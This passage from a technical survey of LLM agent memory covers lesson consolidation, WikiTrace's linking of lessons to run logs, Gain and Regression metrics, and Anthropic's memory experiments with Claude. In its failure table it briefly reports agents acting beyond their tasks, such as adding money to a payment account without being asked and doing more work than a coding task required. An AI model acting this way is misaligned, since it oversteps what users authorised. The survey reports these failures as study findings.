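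A model can also make a lesson too narrow. When a model saw only one kind of puzzle, its memory kept working on exact repeats but failed on simple variations. In ALFWorld, ACE produced a lesson to stop checking once the mug is hot and put it in the cabinet, but heated objects may also belong on a counter, a shelf or elsewhere. ACE stores lessons as separate items, which protects against losing the whole list at once but doesn't stop an individual item from being too specific.

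A lesson can also change without its record of support showing it. In a test of ExpeL, the highest-rated insight began as specific advice about examining an object with a lamp or other tool. After 200 rounds of updates, it had become advice to "prioritize actions that directly advance the current subgoal", which applies to nearly any task. By then it had 99 votes, but most were for earlier versions, because ExpeL kept the count when it edited the text.

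*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a system that instead counts how many times the agent has independently derived a lesson, and preserves that count when it merges lessons. Independent derivations are better evidence than a model's votes. But if a merge changes a lesson's content, the new version still inherits the count, even though the agent didn't independently derive that version.

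Ding and colleagues interpret Zhang and colleagues' results as showing that the harm depends on how much an agent has written, not on any single bad entry. One of the WebShop experiments is evidence against this. The memory contained eight workflows, and the last advised turning to the next page of results when nothing matched, without saying when to stop. With all eight, GPT-5.4-mini bought exactly the right product in 7 of 50 tasks and turned the page 421 times. Without that workflow, it succeeded in 14 tasks and turned the page 181 times.

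Bad advice can also crowd out good advice. GPT-5.4 wrote ten general notes for ALFWorld, and GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model, then rewrote them 200 times as it read additional successful runs. Another model, Qwen3.5-27B, completed 41 of 48 tasks with the original notes, 22 with the final ones and 19 with none. By the end, 21 of the 38 notes contained the same instruction to light objects with a desk lamp, which matters in only 8 of the 48 tasks. A stronger model might have done less damage, but the experiment shows that repeated rewriting can make good notes less useful.

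### Adding, deleting and rewording

Zhang and colleagues tested which part of an update causes the harm by restricting how GPT-5.4 could change its notes. The model updated them after every puzzle, 400 times in all. Without memory, it solved 38.6 percent of the test puzzles.

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and reword notes | 43.2 |
| Only add notes | 50.0 |
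| Add and delete notes | 64.0 |
| Only add notes, without seeing earlier ones | 70.0 |
| Write no notes and keep the solved puzzles | 76.6 |

The first and third rows differ only in whether the model could reword existing notes, and rewording lowered the score by about 21 points. Deleting notes helped. Hiding the earlier notes also helped, perhaps because the model couldn't build on its own mistakes. But it also couldn't avoid repeating itself, and when it received eight puzzles per update, the notes eventually outgrew its context window. Even with no rewording and no earlier notes in view, lessons did worse than solved puzzles, so some information is lost the first time a model writes a lesson. The first and last rows are averages of ten runs, and the others appear to be single runs, so small differences between rows mean little.

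Another experiment gave the agent separate stores for solved puzzles and lessons. The possible actions were to retain a puzzle, delete an entry, or consolidate puzzles into a lesson. One version of the agent had to consolidate at every step and couldn't keep any puzzles. Another could choose freely, and a third could retain and delete puzzles but not write lessons.

When the agent could choose whether to consolidate, it quickly filled the space for puzzles and wrote few lessons. It had to see 568 examples before its store contained all six kinds of puzzle, whereas the version that had to consolidate was writing general lessons after the first eight. The version that wrote no lessons did at least as well as the one that could choose. When the agent could read only its lessons, it did no better than with no memory.

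The ten repeats don't support the abstract's claim that agents given a free choice were twice as accurate as those forced to consolidate. After 400 steps, free choice scored 49.0 and forced consolidation 43.2 when the agent saw one puzzle at a time, but free choice did worse with eight puzzles at a time (39.8 against 47.8) and with 32 (55.4 against 59.0). The evidence is stronger that solved puzzles are worth keeping and that a model writes better lessons when it waits until it has more examples to compare.

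### Raw runs cannot pile up for ever

Zhang and colleagues accept that keeping every run isn't a permanent solution, because histories grow without limit. In one of their tests, 400 solved puzzles took about 250,000 tokens, and the model had to reread them all for each new puzzle. An agent could search its logs instead, but it would face the retrieval problems of storage-first designs. It could also delete runs it seldom uses, which did little harm to Xiong and colleagues' agents.

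*Use and Disuse* (2026) makes a case for consolidation by removing it from a working system. When the system dropped its oldest text to save space instead of consolidating it, accuracy on ToolBench, a test of tool use, fell from 78.7 to 65.7 percent. In ALFWorld, the agent still succeeded almost every time, but it needed 11.74 actions per task instead of 9.62. In the one task sequence examined, it also began each task with 50,700 tokens of context instead of 19,700. Consolidating old text is evidently better than throwing it away, but the experiment doesn't compare consolidation with keeping the text and searching it.

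### Safer ways to consolidate

Changing an agent's prompt can limit the damage after its memory has gone bad. Zhang and colleagues used GEPA, the automatic prompt search described earlier, to write a new prompt for such an agent. Accuracy rose from 47.9 to 66.3 percent, but the gain came from instructing the model to treat stored strategies as "a tentative hint, not a correct rule".

More precise updates may slow the decline without stopping it. *Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions* (2026) compared several memory systems over 200 successive updates, each starting from the result of the one before. The paper's own system kept the most accurate record, but every system got worse.

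Other designs try to avoid rewriting. Wang and colleagues' agent writes new guidance for each task and then discards it. It also records which way of writing the guidance worked, so that it can choose better next time. They acknowledge that discarded guidance can still have an influence, because its effects remain in the saved run. *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps memories in a network and changes only the links after each use, strengthening those between memories that helped to answer a question together. Its system scored 75.97 percent on LoCoMo, beating the best competitor by 7.17 points, but led by only 1.31 points on LongMemEval. The system can still consolidate memories by merging a new one with an old one when it first stores it.

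*MEMOIR* (Anand, Raj and colleagues, 2026) still merges similar notes but checks each merge first. A model proposes one shorter note to replace the group. Three differently worded prompts are then used to check whether the new note preserves the facts, whether it could still answer future questions, and whether it omits or contradicts anything. At least two of the three checks must pass, or all three if one of the original notes has often helped to answer questions. The new note must also cover enough of the original content and be at least 10 percent shorter. MEMOIR archives the originals so that a developer can undo a bad merge.

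An audit by other models found lost facts in none of 100 checked merges and in 18 of 100 unchecked ones. With only 100 samples, the true rate of loss for checked merges could still be as high as 3 percent. The checks also allowed few merges, so the active store shrank by only 1.42 percent. A more aggressive version that also deleted notes shrank the store by 7.15 percent, but 385 of its 615 operations destroyed evidence.

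Anand and colleagues tested MEMOIR on questions about conversations, where a merge is good if it preserves the facts. Checking for this might well have caught the missing condition in the billing agent's note. It wouldn't catch the problem with the rule about the hot mug, which recorded its source accurately but was too narrow. To find that problem, someone would have to go back to the run the rule came from, or try the rule on a task where the mug belongs somewhere else.

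## Keeping each lesson linked to its evidence: the WikiTrace system

In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) present WikiTrace, which links every lesson to the log of the run it came from. When the agent is about to use a lesson, such as the rule about the hot mug, the agent itself can reopen that log and check the lesson. A promotion gate like Atlas's instead checks a lesson before storage, when nobody yet knows which tasks it will affect.

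### One label for a whole run

A harness often records only whether a run succeeded or failed. A run can contain dozens of actions, and this label doesn't identify the one that decided the outcome. A model that draws a lesson from the run therefore has to guess which action mattered, and under what conditions. In Monday's run, for example, the label "success" applies to the billing agent's two useless rewrites of the date function as well as to the change of time zone.

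Models often misidentify the step that caused a failure. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) contains 1,140 failed runs in which people marked the earliest step that caused the failure. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model Lee and colleagues used to write WikiTrace's lessons, the best of five existing methods found that step in 13.2 percent of the runs. *LongRCA Bench*'s own method found it in 24.1 percent. On a different set of runs, *CatchBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 identified the decisive mistake 45 percent of the time and that newer models miss it in about half the runs.

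One reason is that the first error may look harmless. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a wrong click at step 12 opened an irrelevant page. The agent spent the later steps on failed attempts to recover, and these look worse than the click. A method that scores each step separately will tend to identify one of them as the error. A model can write a useful lesson without finding the exact step, so these figures don't measure the share of lessons that are wrong.

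### Why agents failed tasks they could already do

Lee and colleagues use the term memory-induced degradation for cases where an agent fails a task with memory that it would solve without memory. They tested five memory methods and collected 355 failures on tasks that the same agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared each failed run with a successful run of the same task and identified the first turn where a difference between them led to the failure. The model could attribute the failure to memory only if the agent's reasoning referred to a stored item, or if the agent departed from the successful run by following steps from an item.

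| Cause, according to the judge | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The item was wrong | 70 | A rule misstated when a household task ends |
| The item was sound but didn't cover the task | 41 | Advice on answering requests for information led the agent to send a text nobody had asked for |
| The agent misread or stretched a sound item | 45 | From a limit on changing the items in an order, the agent inferred that it could change the address repeatedly |
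| The agent followed a sound item but passed over a better one | 28 | The agent read only the first page of a contact list and missed one friend of six |
| No link to memory | 171 | The agent added money to a payment account without being asked |

The first four causes account for 184 failures, or 52 percent.

The household example comes from ALFWorld, where the agent had to look at a vase under a desk lamp. ExpeL had written a rule that such tasks are complete once the lamp is on and the object is beside it. The agent turned on the lamp next to the vase and declared the task done, but in ALFWorld the agent has to be holding the object. One of the runs the rule was based on showed this, because the lamp was on from turn 4 with a pencil beside it, but the task ended only at turn 8, when the agent picked up the pencil. That run succeeded, so learning only from successes wouldn't have prevented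 the error.

The judge could read the agent's stated reasons, but could not tell whether the agent would have succeeded without the item. A more direct test would be to remove the suspect item and rerun the task several times.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found similar failures in coding agents. In *MemDev-Bench*, they gave Claude Code, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a history of earlier tasks from the same software project. They tested five memory systems and examined 76 tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. They inspected the failed runs by hand and found 115 in which memory visibly shaped the wrong decision or edit. That is about 3 percent of the 3,420 runs (76 tasks, five systems, three kinds of history and three repeats). Most often, the agent applied an old solution to the wrong component or stage, even after finding the right files. In other cases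 it did more than the task required, or kept following the old solution after evidence against it appeared.

### A lesson, an account and a log

WikiTrace stores three kinds of document for each past run.

- Lessons. Each one gives a piece of advice and the conditions for using it, and names its source run and that run's outcome.
- An account of the run. A model explains why the run succeeded or failed, and cites an observation in support of each explanation.
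- The raw log. This contains every action, result and piece of reasoning, unedited.

A model reads each run once and writes the account and at most three lessons. Nothing merges or rewords the lessons afterwards, so WikiTrace avoids the damage that repeated rewriting does. But this also means the store can contain duplicates and contradictions, which the agent has to sort out for itself.

At the start of a task, the agent receives every lesson (141 in one ALFWorld example) and a list of the three past runs with the most similar tasks. It can search the files containing the accounts and logs but can't change them. Its instructions are to go back to the source when a lesson lacks a detail the agent needs, comes from a failed run, or conflicts with another lesson, and whenever an action fails. According to the instructions, the account of a failed run includes a guess about the cause that is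 "often wrong", and only the raw log is certain.

For example, the false lesson that the date function miscalculates due dates could pass all of Atlas's checks. But if the billing agent opens Monday's log, it will see that the test still failed after two rewrites of that function and passed after the time zone change.

A harness can also do the checking. *ExpGuard* (2026) likewise records the run, actions and observations behind each lesson, but it assesses each lesson's risk before allowing it into the prompt.

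### Gain and Regression

An average score combines the tasks that memory helped to solve with the tasks it spoiled, so Lee and colleagues measure the two separately. Let *B* = 1 if the agent solved a task in at least two of three attempts without memory, and *B* = 0 otherwise. Let *M* = 1 if it solved the task in a given attempt with memory, and *M* = 0 if it failed. Then

Gain = P(*M* = 1 | *B* = 0)

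Regression = P(*M* = 0 | *B* = 1)

Gain is the agent's success rate with memory on tasks it usually failed without memory. Regression is its failure rate with memory on tasks it usually solved without memory.

Suppose an agent with no memory solves six tasks out of ten. With one memory system, it solves three of the four tasks it used to fail, but fails two of the six it used to solve. Gain is 3/4 = 75 percent, Regression is 2/6 = 33 percent, and the score rises from six to seven. With a second system, the agent solves one of the four tasks it used to fail and still solves the original six, so Gain is 25 percent and Regression is zero. Both systems have the same average score, but a company that depends on the original six tasks would much prefer the second.

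Regression matters more as agents improve, because they have more successes to lose. If an agent already solves 95 of 100 tasks, a Gain of 50 percent adds 2.5 solved tasks, while a Regression of only 3 percent removes 2.85. Chen and colleagues found a similar net loss on 50 coding tasks. The agent solved 94 percent of them without memory. When its history included unrelated work, the five memory systems on average led it to solve 3.2 percent of the tasks that it had failed before and to fail 3.7 percent that it had solved, which lowered its score to 93.5 percent.

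### Results on eight sets of tasks

Lee and colleagues tested WikiTrace on eight sets of tasks from five benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks, ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and PlanCraft, are simulated text worlds. In PlanCraft, the agent crafts items from the game Minecraft. The other two are AppWorld and a benchmark in which the agent serves a simulated shop customer. For each benchmark, every method built its memory from the same set of 38 to 54 practice runs. ReasoningBank, one of the methods in the table, draws strategies from successes and failures and retrieves the strategies that came from similar tasks. "Lessons alone" is WikiTrace's set of lessons without the accounts, the logs or the instructions to check them.

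| Memory | Average of all eight | PlanCraft, new items | AppWorld, new apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 56.3 | 72.7 |
| ExpeL | 80.3 | 51.0 | 70.0 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 81.6 | 57.3 | 73.4 |
| ReasoningBank | 81.7 | 61.3 | 70.7 |
| Lessons alone | 87.0 | 73.0 | 73.7 |
| WikiTrace | 90.2 | 81.3 | 75.8 |

WikiTrace scored 10.7 points higher than no memory, and lessons alone account for 7.5 of those points. The other 3.2 points are WikiTrace's gain over lessons alone, about half of which comes from PlanCraft. WikiTrace scored highest on all eight sets, although on some of them its lead was smaller than the variation between repeats.

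Lee and colleagues compared WikiTrace with a weaker version of ExpeL than the original. They allowed it only one attempt at each practice task, so it had no failures to compare with successes, and they left out its worked examples. They also didn't compare WikiTrace with an agent that could search the logs but had no lessons. That comparison is important because past runs were effective as worked examples in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

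Lee and colleagues attribute the 3.2 points to the agent's access to its source runs, but the prompts differed in other ways. The prompt for WikiTrace's agent showed whether each lesson came from a success or a failure and included a warning about the failures. The agent with lessons alone didn't get the warning and could see the outcomes of only the three most similar runs. In the text-world runs where WikiTrace's agent never opened a source, it still did better by 0.6 to 12.4 points, depending on the group of tasks, and reported relying on 19 to 28 percent fewer lessons. Some of the benefit may therefore come from treating lessons more sceptically, which takes almost no extra resources.

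### How much apparent harm is chance

Regression was 4.5 percent with WikiTrace and 6.5 percent with lessons alone. On average, the agent with WikiTrace failed 26 of the 649 tasks it usually solved without memory, compared with 39 with lessons alone. But Lee and colleagues also ran the agent three more times without memory and scored those runs the same way. Regression in those runs was 9.7 percent.

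An agent whose results vary from run to run will show this kind of "harm" even without memory. Suppose it solves a certain task 80 percent of the time. It has a 90 percent chance of succeeding in at least two of its first three attempts, so the task will probably count as one it can do, but it will still fail the next attempt one time in five.

Differences of this size are common. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each coding agent ten times on the same 500 tasks, and the same agent's scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One agent solved 34.4 percent of the tasks in a typical attempt but only 15.5 percent in every one of five attempts. Making the model always choose its most likely next word didn't remove the variation.

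The right baseline for a memory system's Regression is therefore the reruns' 9.7 percent, not zero. Against that baseline, both versions of Lee and colleagues' memory prevented more failures than they caused on tasks the agent could usually do. Regression for the three earlier methods was about the same as for the reruns or higher, so the averages are weak evidence that those methods did net harm. Chance also produces Gain, since an agent sometimes solves a task it usually fails. After subtracting the reruns' Gain, WikiTrace had a Gain of 35 points, compared with 27 for lessons alone and 7 to 14 for the earlier methods.

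Memory can still do harm in individual cases, as when the agent in the lamp task followed a false rule. By the judge's classification, lessons that were wrong or didn't cover the task caused 26 failures with lessons alone and 13 with WikiTrace. Failures from misread or stretched lessons rose from 2 to 6. That change is too small to mean much, but access to a log doesn't obviously help an agent that misunderstands a sound lesson.

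Harm from memory was rare in another large test. In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) examined 8,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three memory systems. Each system's success rate was within 0.4 points of the rate without memory. A language model judged which stored items the agent had acted on and what effect each had. Of 714 such items, 421 helped and 16 did harm, though the judge couldn't determine the effect of 213. Only 11 of the roughly 2,200 failed runs contained a harmful use of memory. That share is far below Lee and colleagues' 52 percent, partly because Lee and colleagues looked only at failures on tasks the agent had always solved, where memory is a more likely cause. The agents in Xu and colleagues' runs also ignored most of what they received, and most of it was irrelevant to the task.

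### When the agent looked, and what it found

In the three text worlds, WikiTrace's agent opened an account or a log in 430 of 1,605 runs, or about 27 percent. The share was 44 percent on tasks that the agent without memory never solved and 22 percent on tasks that the agent without memory always solved. A panel of three language models judged that reading the account or log changed the agent's plan in 43 percent of the runs where it opened one, or about one in nine of all runs. The judges agreed only moderately.

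Checking past runs seems to have helped most after an action failed. When the agent then searched the logs for a specific fact, such as how to write a command, it scored 17.3 points higher than the agent with lessons alone on the same tasks. When it opened a past run as a routine precaution, it scored 3.4 points higher. In one PlanCraft task, a lesson from a failed run ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. The agent opened the successful run, saw that the procedure had worked, and completed the task. The agent with lessons alone followed the wrong advice and failed.

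Lessons from failures are useful despite the guesswork. On PlanCraft and ScienceWorld, agents did better with lessons from failed runs than with lessons from successful runs, and best with both. But when agents had only lessons from failed runs, without access to their sources, Regression was 9.3 percent on PlanCraft and 9.4 percent on ScienceWorld. Access to the sources reduced it to 7.1 percent on PlanCraft but only to 8.9 percent on ScienceWorld.

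### Cost, a second model and a growing memory

Because reading logs uses tokens, WikiTrace cost on average 1.17 times as much per task as lessons alone, which seems a modest increase for a gain of 3.2 points. Putting whole logs in the prompt uses far more tokens. In Chen and colleagues' harder tasks, an agent given the complete logs of its earlier work read between 16 and 33 million tokens per task, compared with about 6 million for the memory systems. Over all their tasks, the agent with complete logs finished in about a third fewer steps than with no memory, apparently because the logs preserved details that the shorter memories had dropped. WikiTrace's agent can find the same details by reading only the parts of the logs it needs.

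Lee and colleagues repeated the test on PlanCraft and ScienceWorld with a second model, GLM-5.3-flash. The model averaged 71.2 without memory, 90.9 with lessons alone and 92.7 with WikiTrace. The order was the same as before, but access to the sources added only 1.8 points, compared with 4.7 for DeepSeek on the same tasks. The second model did so well with lessons alone that there was less left to correct.

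The agent mostly decides when to look, and it may not look when it should. In *Experience Rot*, the share of agents' runs that included a lookup fell from 4 percent to zero as the agents gained experience with a tool. WikiTrace's instructions for AppWorld and the shop are stricter and tell the agent to check the lessons it will rely on before doing anything else.

A log can also support a false lesson if it omits the real cause of a success, such as a colleague restarting the server. And if the test machine's settings have changed since Monday, the log will accurately describe conditions that no longer hold.

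Lee and colleagues built each memory before testing and didn't change it afterwards, so they didn't have to deal with outdated lessons or a growing store. WikiTrace never deletes a lesson and puts every lesson into every prompt. Each run can produce up to three lessons, so a thousand runs could produce three thousand, and the harness would have to start choosing which ones to show the agent.

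## Letting the model choose its notes: Anthropic's experiments with Claude

A working agent has to keep adding to its memory, unlike the agent in the WikiTrace tests. Anthropic leaves most of that job to Claude, which decides what to write down during a task and checks its notes against the logs between tasks. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* describes the experiments behind this design, and press accounts, especially the one by 机器之心, give the models, tasks and scores.

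In May 2026, Anthropic added the offline review to Claude Managed Agents, its hosted service for running agents, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) promotes the feature as a way to "build self-improving agents". Because Anthropic sells the design, it had a commercial reason to publish favourable results, although the accounts also include several failures.

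### Logs, notes, wiki pages and preloaded text

Anthropic's design has four layers, which 박 (2026), in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*, lays out in a table.

- Session logs. These record the user's requests, Claude's actions and what it observed.
- Notes. Claude writes observations, rules and plans into a folder that it can read in later sessions.
- Wiki pages. Each page collects what Claude knows about one topic and links to related pages and notes.
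- Preloaded text. The harness puts a short text into the prompt at the start of every session, so Claude doesn't have to search for it.

Anthropic calls the offline review "dreaming", after the way a sleeping brain replays some of the day's experiences and turns them into lasting knowledge. When the agent has no work to do, Claude rereads logs and notes, corrects errors, merges duplicates, builds wiki pages and chooses what to preload. As 박 points out, none of the experiments shows that an agent remembers the way a brain does.

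Like any standing instruction, a preloaded note reaches every session, even when it is wrong. According to the Claude Code documentation, Claude also follows long instruction files less reliably. Claude Code therefore loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file, which serves as an index to the rest of its memory.

### What Claude wrote down about a database

"Every note is a prediction that something will matter later," as Lorica puts it. A rule is worth writing down only if the same pattern comes up again, and a checked fact is worth keeping if a later session will use it without rechecking it. If the prediction is wrong, the note wastes space and reading time.

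Anthropic used a task from Continual Learning Bench to test how well different Claude models make these predictions. Claude answers a series of questions by querying a database. After each answer, it learns the correct one and can save notes in a memory folder. Every question starts a new session, and only the memory folder carries over.

To learn from a wrong answer, a model has to record the failure, guess the cause, test the guess and turn the result into a rule. According to 机器之心, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got only as far as leaving untested guesses scattered across files. Opus 4.7 kept a single reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Sonnet 5 labelled answers as confirmed after grading and wrote corrections to the wrong ones. Opus 5 was the first to complete all the steps. Most of its entries gave a rule, the evidence for it, earlier answers and warnings about pitfalls.

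The table shows average scores for three of the newer models, as 박 reports them.

| Model | No memory | With memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | about 0.26 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 |

Memory clearly helped all three models. But Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 gained less than Opus 5, because they started higher and finished at about the same level. Perhaps no note about earlier questions could help with the remaining ones.

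The harness also gave Claude the right answer every time, an advantage most working agents lack. Xiong and colleagues' agents learned well with the same kind of feedback, but much less well when a language model judged their work. The database scores are evidence that Claude can turn reliable feedback into good notes, but they don't show what it would write with unreliable feedback.

### "Record only failures"

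In the main database test, Anthropic told the models little more than that a memory folder was available. It then added specific rules about what to write, one at a time. When told to record only failures, Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 lost most of their gains from memory.

The rule keeps only failures, which show where the agent needs help, but it can discard working queries from correct answers. If a later question needs the same query, the agent has to work it out again. Lee and colleagues' agents likewise did best with lessons from both failures and successes.

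Sonnet 4.6, an older model, often didn't open its memory files at all, and it seldom tested its guesses about why an answer was wrong. Its score nearly doubled when Anthropic told it to read the files before answering and to test its guesses explicitly. Sonnet 5 read its notes first about nine times in ten without being told to, compared with less than half the time for Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic concludes that its strongest models need to know what the memory is for, but not how to use it. It now simply tells them to make a note when somebody asks for one or when something is clearly worth keeping. The evidence doesn't fully support Anthropic's conclusion, because one bad rule doesn't show that every rule would hurt. A rule to record the source of each note, for instance, would not force the model to discard anything.

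### 413 files and one badge

Anthropic also had Claude play *Pokémon Red*, a 1996 game in which the player explores a large map, catches and trains creatures, and wins badges by defeating the leaders of eight gyms. Each model had a folder for notes, and Anthropic compared the folders of Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, and the much newer Fable 5 after each had played about 10,000 steps.

Sonnet 3.7 wrote a file for nearly every battle, item and character it encountered. It had won one badge and ended up with 413 files in 225 folders. Fable 5 had won four badges and kept nine files in two folders, plus a top-level file called global.md. Lorica counts ten files and 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, counts nine, presumably because only Lorica includes global.md.

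The game's state changes constantly, so Sonnet 3.7's detailed records kept going out of date, and it spent more and more effort maintaining them. Near step 10,000, it started its fourth "main" memory folder. Over the next 17 steps, it created six files, deleted nine and took no actions in the game.

Fable 5 left out whatever the game would show it anyway, such as its money or map position. It wrote down its current goal, plans for the gyms, routes, and strategies it had worked out, which it would otherwise have lost. Khatri and Kozyrev and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about instruction files for coding agents.

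Not all of Fable 5's rules were well founded. It threw seven balls at a Magikarp, one of the easiest Pokémon to catch, and missed every time. Then it changed the timing of its button presses and caught the Magikarp immediately, so it wrote down a rule to change the timing whenever three balls in a row fail. But catching a Pokémon depends partly on chance, so a single success is weak evidence that the timing mattered. The note probably did no harm, since pressing buttons more slowly takes very little extra time.

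### Better notes or a better player?

The comparison in *Pokémon Red* can't show how much of Fable 5's lead came from its notes. Fable 5 is a far stronger model and would very likely have got further than Sonnet 3.7 with the same notes, or with none. Anthropic could have tested this by giving each model the other's folder or having both play without one, but no such runs appear in the accounts. Opus 5.5 also kept a small set of notes, revised them as it played, and finished the game. It is likewise unclear how much the notes contributed to its success.

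The 17 steps that Sonnet 3.7 spent taking notes instead of making a move are better evidence that notes can hold a player back. It isn't clear how often this happened.

The database test does include scores without memory, so the model's own ability can be separated from the effect of memory. From Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, the score without memory rose by 0.091 while the gain from memory fell by about 0.08, so the improvement was in answering questions unaided. The Sonnet 4.6 result comes from a single model, so its ability stayed the same, and the change in how it used memory alone nearly doubled its score. However, the instruction covered both reading the notes and testing guesses, and the test doesn't separate their effects.

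### The wrong side of Mt. Moon

The clearest test of a single note comes from a mistake Claude made in the game. To get from Pewter City to Cerulean City, the player must go through Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and exit in the east. Near the entrance, a ledge leads back to the road the player came from, and the player can drop down it but not climb back up. Claude used a nearby building, the Pokémon Center, as its landmark.

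The Center stands on the western side, before the cave, but Claude noted it was on the eastern side. When it left the building, Claude concluded it had already crossed the mountain and marked Mt. Moon as done. A few steps later it dropped down the ledge. Its navigation tool didn't show the ledge, so Claude decided it had walked too far west, which left the wrong note intact.

Anthropic then continued the game in two ways. In one, Claude kept the folder unchanged. It dropped down the ledge three times and wrote that it should stop. After an automatic reply telling it to go on, it retreated to Pewter City for supplies and never reached Cerulean City.

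In the other, Anthropic first ran the offline review on the same folder. Claude compared the note about the Center with the session logs, found the error and rewrote the note. With the corrected note, it walked straight back to Mt. Moon and went on to Cerulean City.

Both continuations started from the same mistake, so the stronger-player problem doesn't arise. But this is one pair of runs, and Anthropic chose a folder it knew contained an important error. The comparison doesn't show how many errors a review would find in an ordinary folder, or how many correct notes the review would make worse.

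A reviewer could correct the note from the logs because the logs contained observations that contradicted it. But they also contained Claude's own statements that the mountain was behind it, and a reviewer that gave these as much weight as the observations might well have confirmed the error.

WikiTrace's agent checks a lesson when it is about to use it. A reviewer working between sessions has to predict which notes will matter, but each correction helps every later session.

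### When a wiki helps

Anthropic tested the wiki pages on the internal documents of Stainless, a software company it had bought in May 2026. The collection held about 350,000 files, or 420 million tokens. In up to 128 successive sessions, Opus 5 agents explored the files, wrote and corrected linked pages, merged duplicates and checked the pages' statements against the original files. Anthropic then asked Claude 25 questions about the collection and measured what share of the grading criteria its answers met.

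| What Claude could use | Criteria met (percent) |
|---|---|
| Wiki after 2 sessions | 13 |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48 |
| Search | 53 |
| Search and wiki | 61 |

Claude did worse with the wiki alone than with search alone, even once the wiki was finished. It did best with both, and used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question than with search alone. Over 25 questions, that saves about 500,000 tokens, or fewer than 4,000 for each session that went into building the wiki. A company would have to ask many more questions before the wiki saved more tokens than it took to build. With only 25 questions, some of the 8-point gain may also be due to chance.

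The wiki helped more on 24 questions about company mergers, taken from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work. More than half required information from several files, and many called for judgement or arithmetic. Claude scored 87 percent with the wiki and 73 percent with search alone. The wiki brought no clear gain on another task from the same benchmark, in which most of the points depended on facts that a search could find in a single file.

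In one case, Claude turned ten documents totaling 115 kilobytes into a 68-page wiki of 203 kilobytes. The originals amount to perhaps 30,000 tokens, so Claude could have read them directly instead.

A wiki's omissions depend on the instructions for building it. In a simulated company purchase, Claude had to write a brief from a set of contracts. Several agents had built the wiki and recorded the contract terms in a shared table, where they overwrote one another's entries. The brief covered 41 of 57 required facts, or 72 percent. Anthropic then had Claude study the failures, revise the instructions and rebuild the wiki. This time, one agent wrote a separate page for each contract and quoted the terms word for word, and coverage rose to 100 percent, according to 杨.

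Claude seems to have revised the instructions after failures on the same brief it was then scored on, so a new set of contracts might give a lower figure. Coverage improved when the agents kept the original wording of the terms instead of summarising them together, which fits what Zhang and colleagues found about consolidation.

These are tests of how to organise documents that other people wrote, so they are better evidence about search than about learning from experience. 박 also warns against combining Anthropic's results into one ranking of memory methods, because the experiments use different models, data and scoring.

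### How much freedom to give a strong model

Zhang and colleagues' results are the main reason to doubt that a strong model will manage its memory well on its own. The scores of all four newer models fell from their peak as the models kept revising their own notes. Mt. Moon is a small example of how this can happen. Claude had three chances in the game to notice that its note was wrong, and each time it explained the evidence in a way that fitted the note.

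The Stainless wiki kept improving over 128 sessions of rewriting, apparently without the decline that Zhang and colleagues observed. One likely reason is that the agents could check each page against the original files, whereas a model that revises a lesson from its previous version has nothing to check it against. The files also stayed the same throughout, so no page could go out of date. Neither experiment tested whether offline review would keep a set of lessons sound through hundreds of updates in a setting that changes.

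The review may also be unnecessary for a strong model with good logs, since Kumar found that adding it brought no gain on question-answering benchmarks. But in *Pokémon Red*, Claude had no reason to search the log for a building's position that it already treated as known. An informative experiment would test one model on a long series of tasks with logs alone, with notes, and with notes plus review.

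Anthropic doesn't treat the problem as solved. By 杨's account, it acknowledges that taking notes during work draws effort away from the task, that offline review is too expensive to run continuously on every memory, and that invented and outdated statements still get into memory. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model's judgement, a log of all changes that shows which agent and session each memory came from. Developers can use the log to trace a bad note, but only after somebody notices that it is bad.

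### Training a model to store and delete

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a model to manage memory, instead of relying on its existing judgement. The model tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a 2025 survey, describes a shift from memory systems that follow prompts and hand-written rules towards systems that learn some or all of their memory operations this way.

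*Memory-R1* (2025) trains one model, the memory manager, to decide whether each new fact from a conversation calls for adding an entry, updating or deleting an existing one, or doing nothing. A second model, which stays fixed during training, then uses the resulting memory to answer a question. The manager's reward depends on whether that answer is correct.

Suppose the memory records that a user works at a bank, and the user then mentions a new job at a hospital. If the manager does nothing, the second model will give the wrong employer when asked, and the manager gets a low reward. If it updates the entry, it gets a high one. Over many such cases, the manager learns to replace outdated facts like this one, though nobody wrote a rule about jobs.

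However, the manager gets the same reward whether or not it kept the name of the old employer, unless some question is about it. *DeltaMem* (2026) criticizes training on later tasks for this reason, since they can't cover every entry in the memory. It proposes rewarding the update directly, so that the reward also covers entries no question touches. The reward uses a measure based on Levenshtein distance, the number of edits needed to turn one text into another. But this presumably also requires a standard for what the memory should contain, and nobody has such a standard for an agent's lessons, as opposed to facts about a user.

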